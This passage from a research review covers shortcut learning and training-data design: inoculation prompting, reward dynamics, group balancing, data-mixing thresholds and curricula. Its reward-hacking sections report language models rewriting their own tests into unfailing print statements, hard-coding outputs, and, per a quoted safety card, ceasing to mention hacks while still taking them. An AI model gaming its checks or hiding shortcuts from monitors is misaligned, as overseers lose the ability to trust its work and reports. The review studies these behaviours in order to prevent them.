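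Models still learn something about the trait when trained with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to say its name was Hitler in 31% of answers to a question with a particular format. They added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In seven of ten runs, the rate fell to 1% or less when they tested the model without the instruction. When they put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

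They also tested whether inoculation works better when the training answers are less surprising. They trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong trivia answers that either it or another model had written under the same instruction. When the instruction was present at test time, about 12% of GPT-4.1's answers to other questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, and about 22% after training on the other model's. In further experiments with two other models, this kind of misalignment increased with the loss on the training answers. These results support Tan and colleagues' explanation, although not every model reliably benefited from training on its own answers.

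Several 2026 papers try to make the instruction harder to trigger by accident:

- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces an English label with a specially trained token. In the main tests, 12–32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed the English label, compared with at most 8% after training with the new token.
- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also uses a new token, but its models remained sensitive to related words. Their misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine.
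- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction to only some of the examples. On average over six set-ups, this reduced the unwanted trait and preserved more of the wanted one, but it didn't help in every set-up.

### When a trick and a real solution earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from the answers it produces. Suppose that on a coding problem, it uses a trick that gets a wrong answer past the scoring program in 5% of attempts and finds a real solution in 0.1%. Both earn a reward of 1 and the remaining attempts earn 0, so the average reward is 0.051.

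A policy gradient makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. As a simple model, give each type of attempt k a score zₖ, and let its probability pₖ be proportional to e^(zₖ). The average push on the score is then

push on zₖ = pₖ × (reward for k − average reward)

The push is 0.05 × 0.949 = 0.047 for the trick and 0.001 × 0.949 = 0.00095 for the real solution. It is 50 times as strong for the trick only because the model finds the trick 50 times as often.

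If the model follows these equations, the gap widens:

| Trick | Real solution | Failures | Push on trick | Push on real solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.10% | 94.9% | 0.047 | 0.00095 |
| 50% | 0.23% | 49.8% | 0.25 | 0.0011 |
| 90% | 0.14% | 9.9% | 0.089 | 0.00014 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 0.0094 | 0.000004 |

The real solution becomes more common at first, because both types of success replace failures, then rarer as the trick takes over. By the time the model uses the trick in 99% of attempts, training reinforces the real solution about 200 times more weakly than at the start. A perfect shortcut in ordinary training leaves just as little to gain from learning the real solution, but the data still contains the correct answers. In reinforcement learning the model has to produce them itself, and it now does so only about once in 2,000 attempts.

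Many developers use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. It subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. This makes the signal fade more slowly, but it still disappears when all the attempts earn the same reward. If the model makes 16 attempts and uses the trick 99% of the time, all 16 earn the same reward in about 85% of groups.

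Halving the reward for the trick wouldn't help much at the start, when the push towards it would still be about 24 times as strong as the push towards a real solution. It would matter more once the model used the trick 99% of the time. A real solution would then earn about 0.5 more than average instead of 0.01 more, so training would still push the model towards real solutions if it ever produced one.

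### Reward hacking in coding tasks

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested whether it competes with real solutions. They trained two models with 3 to 4 billion weights on medium and hard programming problems, and let the models rewrite the function that tested their code. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests.

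At first, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but their code usually failed even the new tests. After about ten steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems properly, with little success. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that couldn't fail, and this became their main approach. The same three phases occurred in five runs of each model.

Wu and Tang then changed how much reward the models could get from real solutions. When they used easy and medium problems instead, one model kept solving them properly and never returned to the trick, but the other, which solved fewer problems, still returned to it. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the trick took over in both models.

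This is good evidence of competition, because the timing of the trick changed when Wu and Tang changed the supply of real solutions. It is weaker evidence that the trick prevents a model from learning to program. Testing that would require removing the trick and seeing whether the model learned to solve problems that it otherwise wouldn't.

The starting rates in the arithmetic aren't enough to predict what a real model will do. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when hacks reached half of a model's attempts. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach this point. The equations also treat each problem separately, but in these runs rewarding a hack on one problem could make hacks more likely on others.

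In one set-up, the models could see a few of the tests. Among the attempts that passed only those tests, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common at first and hard-coded outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A trick that works on many problems may spread faster than a mistake that is initially more common but has to be found anew for each problem.

More attempts per problem could also make hacking take over sooner. If a trick occurs in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of finding it at least once on a given problem is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 6.2% with 64. The same is true of rare real solutions, so this doesn't fully explain why more attempts would favour the trick.

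Starting with easy problems had a similar effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until later, when there are few real solutions to compete with the hacks. This doesn't contradict Wu and Tang's results, because they made the whole set of problems easier instead of changing the order. Deng and colleagues also used a simulation to choose four better orders, which delayed the point where hacking took over by 96.6% on average. They aimed to predict when hacking would take over, so their runs don't directly test whether hacking delays the real skill.

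Models that learn to hack one task can go on to hack others, much as models that learn to give bad advice on one subject can give it on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on harder programming problems after they had learned to hack in a simpler setting. In three models, 10–14% of the answers that passed the visible tests were cheats. This carry-over resembles the general solution in fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a general habit of hacking was easier to learn than a narrow one.

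*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for the model. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the model's safety card on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. It was apparently easier for the model to stop mentioning shortcuts than to stop taking them, but Google was analysing an existing run and did not test the order in which a model learns behaviours.

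## How should training data be built so that the target behaviour is learned?

Dataset builders can control how often a shortcut works, how much of the data needs the target behaviour, which examples repeat and when each kind appears during training. Changing the format can also help, as reversed answers did in the path-star task and inoculation prompts did in fine-tuning. Each change has a drawback, and a change that helps with one task can harm performance on another.

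### Making the shortcut less useful

A shortcut that is wrong more often reduces the loss less, which leaves more training signal for the target behaviour. The table uses the yes/no task from the worked example, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

| Shortcut is right | Loss using the shortcut alone | Share of the loss removed | Signal left for the target behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.056 | 92% | 4% |
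| 90% | 0.325 | 53% | 36% |
| 75% | 0.562 | 19% | 75% |
| 60% | 0.673 | 3% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0% | 100% |

Perfect balance is therefore rarely worth much extra effort. When the shortcut predicts the correct label 60% of the time, relying on it lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, so the target behaviour still gets almost its full training signal.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples and the shortcut is right on 900 of them. The other 100 are conflict examples, where the shortcut is wrong. To lower the shortcut's accuracy to 60%, the designer can write 500 new conflict examples, discard 750 of the examples where the shortcut works, or count each existing conflict example six times. Writing examples takes labour, and discarding them loses data. Counting the conflict examples six times avoids both problems but adds no information, so a large network may memorise those 100 examples.

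Two better-known methods set the weights automatically. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training examples into groups by correct answer and by shortcut, then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = the largest, over all groups, of the average loss in that group

With ordinary training, a network that relies on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time minimises its loss by predicting with 90% confidence. Under group DRO, it does best at 50% confidence, because any more would raise the loss in the groups where the shortcut is wrong. Its loss is then the same as if it guessed, so using the shortcut doesn't reduce the loss.

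Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided this by using networks' tendency to learn the shortcut first. They trained a network briefly, collected the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second network on a dataset that repeated those examples many times. Averaged over four tasks, this raised accuracy on the worst group by 16.2 percentage points over standard training and lowered overall accuracy by 4.2 points. The method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO.

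### How well balancing and reweighting work

Later work found smaller gains. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with plain balancing on the same four datasets:

- photographs of birds, where the background suggests whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird
- photographs of celebrities, where the person's sex suggests whether their hair is blond
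- pairs of sentences, where words like "never" suggest that the second contradicts the first
- online comments, where a mention of certain identities suggests that a comment is toxic

The table shows the percentage each method got right in its worst group.

| Method | Group labels in training | Birds | Hair | Sentences | Comments | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
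| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Equal weight for each answer | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Equal weight for each group | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Just Train Twice hardly improved on standard training here. Group DRO was clearly better than balancing only on the sentence pairs.

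Discarding images until every group in the bird dataset was as small as the smallest, which has 56, left only 224 of the 4,795 training images. A network trained on those 224 still did better on its worst group than one trained on all 4,795. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped it learn from so few images. Discarding data also made training about seven times faster than training with group DRO.

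Idrissi and colleagues also built a small artificial task in which each example had one reliable feature, one shortcut and 1,200 random numbers that a model could use to memorise it. Reweighting the groups worked only if training stopped early, because accuracy on the worst group later declined.

Group labels mattered most for choosing the final model. All the methods in the table used a validation set with group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the researchers chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. For standard training it fell by 15.6 points, nearly as much as the gain from Just Train Twice. A set of known conflict examples is therefore valuable for validation even if the training data stays the same.

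Differences of a few points between methods mean little, because results for the same method can vary that much between papers. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for group DRO on the bird dataset, where Idrissi and colleagues got 87.1%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO gave fairly consistent improvements but took more computation, and on one dataset made the network less accurate on the majority groups. In the same study, methods that use explanations of the network's decisions did better on average.

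*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) refines the weighting of training data by giving each image its own weight. The largest weights go to conflict examples and to images whose background is somewhere between land and water. The method uses group labels only for validation, yet it matches or beats several methods that also use them for training.

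### When another shortcut takes over

Real datasets contain several shortcuts, and making one useless can lead a model to rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect and traces it to work from 2023. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in language models and leaves solving it to future research.

Balancing the training data against one shortcut can make another more useful for reducing loss. Suppose shortcut A is right 90% of the time and shortcut B 80%, and their errors are independent. A alone brings the cross-entropy loss down to 0.325, and adding B brings it to 0.252, a further reduction of 0.073. If the data are balanced so that A is right only half the time, B alone brings the loss from 0.693 to 0.500. This reduction of 0.193 is 2.6 times as large as before, although B is right just as often.

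Balancing the data across all shortcuts at once soon becomes impractical. Five yes/no shortcuts and two possible answers make 64 groups. If each shortcut is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are wrong on only one example in 100,000. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) similarly criticises reweighting because the few examples in a small group don't cover the variety of cases that belong to it, and groups get smaller with each additional shortcut.

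An alternative is to edit the examples, for instance by replacing a photograph's background while keeping its label. This can remove a shortcut completely if the edits cover every form it takes. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that in practice the edits cover only some of the shortcuts.

No method can identify shortcuts from the training data alone. In the pictures of stars and moons from the first section, shape and position always agreed, so the data could not show which one the researchers cared about. Someone has to provide that information through group labels, edits or conflict examples.

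### Why a model may ignore a rare source

Adding examples of a rare skill to the training data can help a model learn it, but the improvement may be very uneven. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a small increase can have no effect unless it crosses a threshold.

Researchers invented biographies containing five facts each, such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They trained Pythia-style models on the mixture and tested whether the models could complete sentences about each person. Most training runs lasted 32 billion tokens.

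| Model | Number of biographies | Little or nothing learned | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million weights | 320,000 | Biographies up to 25% of the data | Steady improvement above 30% |
| 410 million weights | 1.28 million | Biographies up to 30% of the data | 80% accuracy at 40% of the data |

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies making up 20% of the data, the researchers trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, so that each person appeared about 3,000 times. The model's accuracy stayed near zero.

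Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Let r be the share of biographies in the data. Suppose that using one more unit of capacity for biographies lowers the loss on biographies by b, and that using it for web text lowers the loss on web text by w. The biographies are the better use of that unit only if

r × b > (1 − r) × w

If b = 0.006 and w = 0.002, the two sides are equal at r = 25%. At 20%, using the capacity for biographies would lower the total loss by 0.0012, and using it for web text would lower it by 0.0016, so web text is the better use. At 30%, the reductions are 0.0018 and 0.0014, so biographies are better. Accuracy rises so sharply because every biography is equally common, so they all become worth learning at the same value of r.

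A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from devoting another unit of capacity to that text. If w falls to 0.001, the threshold drops from 25% to about 14%.

Here, ignoring the rare source gives the lowest total loss that a model of that size can reach, whereas under gradient starvation or competition for updates, the model could do better by learning the target behaviour. The theory assumes ideal training, but it predicts how the threshold changes with model size. In a test with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, a model ten times as large could learn facts roughly 14 times as rare, compared with the theory's prediction of 19 times.

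The thresholds are much higher than the 0.01–0.1% that Chan and colleagues found for comparing countries, probably because the 320,000 people have 1.6 million unrelated facts between them, while the comparison task needs only a ranking of about 216 countries. Rules can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues found one for calculating the slope of a line between two points, with new numbers every time.

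Raising the share of target data eventually harms other abilities. When biographies made up 30% of the data, the 410-million-weight model's average score on general tests dropped by 2.09 percentage points, and it still had learned almost none of the biographies. The researchers tried two ways to make each fact appear more often without increasing the biographies' share of the data.

One approach was to remove some people's biographies from the training data. Keeping 25% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%. At 62.5%, accuracy fell back to near zero because each person was again too rare. The model never learns about the people who were removed, so this helps only if knowing about some people is better than knowing about none.

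The other method was to write the facts more briefly. For real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added short lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these lines came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts, even though biographical text still made up 10% of the training data.

Evidence from much larger models suggests that both frequency and size matter. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 language models recalled scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve that depended on model size and on how common the topic was in the training data. Across 16 of the models, this curve explained about 60% of the variation. The change is more gradual than in the biography experiments, which makes sense because real topics vary in how hard they are to learn. The study compared models without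 changing their training data, so it is weaker evidence about cause.

### Repeating some facts more than others

A model can also need time to develop a mechanism for recalling facts before it can learn many of them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this by training a 44-million-weight transformer on another set of invented biographies, usually of 64,000 people. They tested it on new sentences about the same people, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the wording.

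The model first learned which cities, universities and employers were common. Its loss then plateaued at the level of the best prediction that ignores who the person is. It began to learn about individuals only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name. The researchers tested how much this mattered by training a new model with attention patterns from a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than patterns from an untrained model. A model can guess a likely city just by noticing that the sentence is about a birthplace, so learning this easy solution had drawn attention away from the name.

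Making some people appear more often than others in the training data shortened the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the chance of seeing person i proportional to 1/i^α, so everyone is equally common when α = 0. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common 1% of 64,000 people account for about 23% of the biographies. A model can learn from these people that names matter, then attend to names in the same way for everyone else.

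Later in training, the model is slow to learn about people who appear rarely in the data. Training on a few people first and then on everyone equally can reduce this problem. With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, this schedule gave 94.9% accuracy. To check that the gain didn't come only from having fewer people to learn, the researchers trained another model on 83,000 people throughout. It got 97.7% of their facts right, which is only 63.3% of the facts about all 128,000.

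Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that models learned to compare countries soonest when every country was about equally common. The results probably differ because a country's frequency is a clue to its size, while a person's frequency in the invented biographies gives no clue to their birthplace. For the biographies, uneven data therefore provide helpful repetition without creating a shortcut.

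Too much repetition can still slow learning. Making the distribution more uneven than this lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model memorised what it saw about a small group.

Leaving facts until fine-tuning works poorly. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly reduced the damage. Fine-tuning worked much better on people who had been rare in the original data, raising accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without the sudden forgetting. It may therefore help to include at least a few examples of each important fact from the start.

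### Does it help to start with easy examples?

Training on easy examples first can build a component that the target behaviour needs, as short searches did in Frydenlund's path-star experiments. It can also give a shortcut time to become established. In Deng and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, starting with easy problems made reward hacking begin sooner.

The order can even help when the easy rule is wrong on the hard examples. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people and small networks sorted eight pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern. One of these features gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the two exceptions.

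Each of the 207 people saw 240 bugs in five blocks. In one group, exceptions made up a quarter of every block. In another group, their share rose from zero in the first block to half in the last, and in a third group it fell from half to zero. Everyone saw each bug equally often. The researchers trained one network on each person's exact sequence. Each network had 32 hidden units with random noise in their activity.

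| Order | Networks that learned the rule and exceptions | Networks that learned only the rule | People who learned the rule and exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptions increase | 51% | 19% | 65% |
| Constant mix | 41% | 40% | 44% |
| Exceptions decrease | 29% | 58% | 19% |

The gradual increase made the shortcut problem worse at first. Average accuracy on exceptions fell to about 22% early in training, well below chance, and then recovered quickly. By the end of training, it was 7 percentage points higher than with a constant mix, while accuracy on the other bugs was 2 points lower.

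The networks might have done better on exceptions only because they had just seen so many of them. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues trained all the networks on one more block with the same ordinary mix. The loss of accuracy on the other bugs disappeared, but a 4-point gain on the exceptions remained. The gain also appeared in 34 of 35 combinations of learning rate and noise.

The researchers suggest that a network learning the simple rule stops representing the features it doesn't need, and that the later exceptions help it recover them. In a second experiment, they first trained networks on a different task. The increasing order then improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points if that task had needed only one feature, but by only 1.8 points if it had needed two. This difference disappeared when they fixed the hidden units and trained only the output, which supports the explanation.

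But the increasing order also balances the data late in training. In the last block, half the bugs are exceptions, so the rule is right only half the time and doesn't reduce the loss. An experiment that moved from easy examples to a constant mix would show how much the easy start contributes by itself.

The task also suits this approach because the full solution still uses the simple rule for most bugs. Recognising grass isn't part of recognising a cow, so there is less reason to expect training on cows in fields to help. Even on the bug task, some networks never got past the simple rule. The researchers add that if exceptions are rare enough, the accuracy lost on other examples can outweigh the gain.

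Training on short sentences first has had mixed results. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, trained models on 96 artificial languages, starting with sentences of three words, then four, and so on up to eight, with a few shorter sentences mixed into each stage. Compared with models trained in random order, these models predicted new sentences of three to eight words less well, but often did as well or better on longer ones. They were also worse at detecting a verb that didn't fit its sentence, with accuracy falling from 81% to 74% for transformers and from 77% to 63% for an older type of network. Forgetting may explain some of the damage, because most of the sentences in the last stage had eight words.

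### The same example can help early and hurt later

If a model learns in stages, an example's value may depend on when the model sees it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured this by estimating how giving one example more weight would change the loss on another. They made many small random changes to a model's weights and recorded the loss on both examples each time:

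influence of example i on example j = −covariance(loss on i, loss on j)

If the losses on two examples rise and fall together, training on one should help with the other. The influence of the first example on the second is then negative, because giving the first more weight would lower the loss on the second.

The researchers started with a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. At first, dog examples helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals and the network was learning to separate animals from plants. Later, dog examples made learning about sparrows harder, because the network was now separating mammals from birds. An update that makes the network treat a dog as more mammal-like can do the same for a sparrow. Removing an example for only part of the training made the most difference at the stage where the researchers' measure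 was highest.

The influence also changed sign in a Pythia model with 14 million weights. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa. As the model learned to tell them apart, learning from one began to interfere with predicting the other.

Lee and colleagues tested whether timing matters in practice by training a small transformer with 3 million weights on ordinary text. For only 500 steps in each run, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that continue a repeated pattern, which induction heads help predict.

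| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
| --- | --- |
| 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | Delayed or failed to form properly |
| 2,000–2,500 | Little change in timing |
| 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner |

The heads formed at about step 7,000 without extra weight and as early as step 5,000 with it. All the runs used the same initial parameters and the same data in the same order, so the difference came from the timing of the extra weight. However, this was a small experiment on one skill.

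Adding more target data may be wasteful, or even harmful, if the model can't use it yet. Waiting is also risky, because Dong found that language models never learned a skill if its data came too late. On this evidence, the safest plan is to include some target data throughout training and test when adding more has the greatest effect.

### A worked procedure

Suppose a company is training a language model to judge whether a reply answers a customer's question. The company has 100,000 question-and-reply pairs, each about 100 tokens long and followed by the label "yes" or "no". Half the labels are "yes".

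The first step is to list every easier way a model could reach the answer. For example, a reply that is long or repeats a word from the question probably answers it, so a model could rely on those cues. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) lists four ways an AI agent could avoid most of the intended search in tasks meant to train it to search for information: one clue may be enough to identify the answer, one page may confirm several clues, the question may contain details the agent should have had to find, or the model may already know the answer.

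Next, the company measures how often each shortcut is right and calculates the loss it could reach alone.

| Solution | Right | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.693 |
| Long replies answer the question | 70% | 0.611 |
| Replies that repeat a word answer the question | 85% | 0.423 |
| Both shortcuts, with independent errors | | 0.380 |

Training a small model on only these two features would show whether the last figure is right. If an ordinary model reaches a much lower loss on new examples early in training, it may have learned a shortcut that isn't on the list.

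Before changing the data, the company holds 2,000 pairs out of training. The repeated word gives the wrong answer on all of them, and the reply's length is also misleading on half, so the company can tell the shortcuts apart. With 1,000 pairs in each half, the standard error for each half is at most 1.6 percentage points.

The repeated-word shortcut is now right on 85,000 pairs and wrong on 13,000 conflict examples. To make it right only 60% of the time, the company can keep just 19,500 of the 85,000 pairs, for a total of 32,500, or keep them all and write about 43,700 new conflict examples. If the company discards data, it should measure the length shortcut again, because once a model is using the repeated word, length now removes about an extra 0.079 of the loss, up from 0.043.

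Small training runs can then show how much of this data the model needs. The company could mix the pairs into a billion tokens of ordinary text at shares of 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. If a model with 100 million weights learns the task at 0.3% but not at 0.1%, the critical density for that model and length of run is between those two shares. A second set of runs with 400 million weights would show how the critical density changes with model size. The relationship that Gu and colleagues measured for facts predicts that it would fall to about a fifth, but nobody knows whether that relationship holds for judging replies. They also warn that a small model's failure may be a poor guide to how a larger one will do.

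In all these runs, the company should track accuracy on the conflict examples, because the total loss barely changes when the model learns the task. If the pairs make up 0.3% of the text and each has one answer token, learning the task perfectly lowers the average loss per token by about 0.00002. The loss on the answers alone is also nearly the same for a model that guesses (0.693) and one that uses the repeated word (0.673), but on the conflict examples the guessing model gets 50% right and the other gets none.

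If accuracy on the conflict examples stays low, the company can run another small test in which neither shortcut predicts the answer. If the model learns the task in this test, the shortcuts were preventing it from learning, and more conflict examples should help. If it still fails, it may need more data or easier steps, such as one-sentence replies to simple questions. Changing the order of the data makes most sense after this test, because the result shows whether the easy examples are helping.

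Researchers have tested these changes on models of very different sizes:

| Change to the data | Largest models in these experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Balancing or reweighting groups | ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text |
| Raising the share of target data | 6.9 billion weights |
| Discarding facts or writing them more briefly | 1 billion and 410 million weights |
| Repeating some people more, or showing them first | 44 million weights |
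| Adding weight at a chosen stage | 3 million weights |
| Increasing the share of exceptions | One layer of 32 hidden units |

Tests on conflict examples are also practical for large models, as Chan and colleagues showed with their country questions on OLMo-2 32B. The advice about order and timing is the least tested, so a company would have the most reason to try those changes in its own small runs first.
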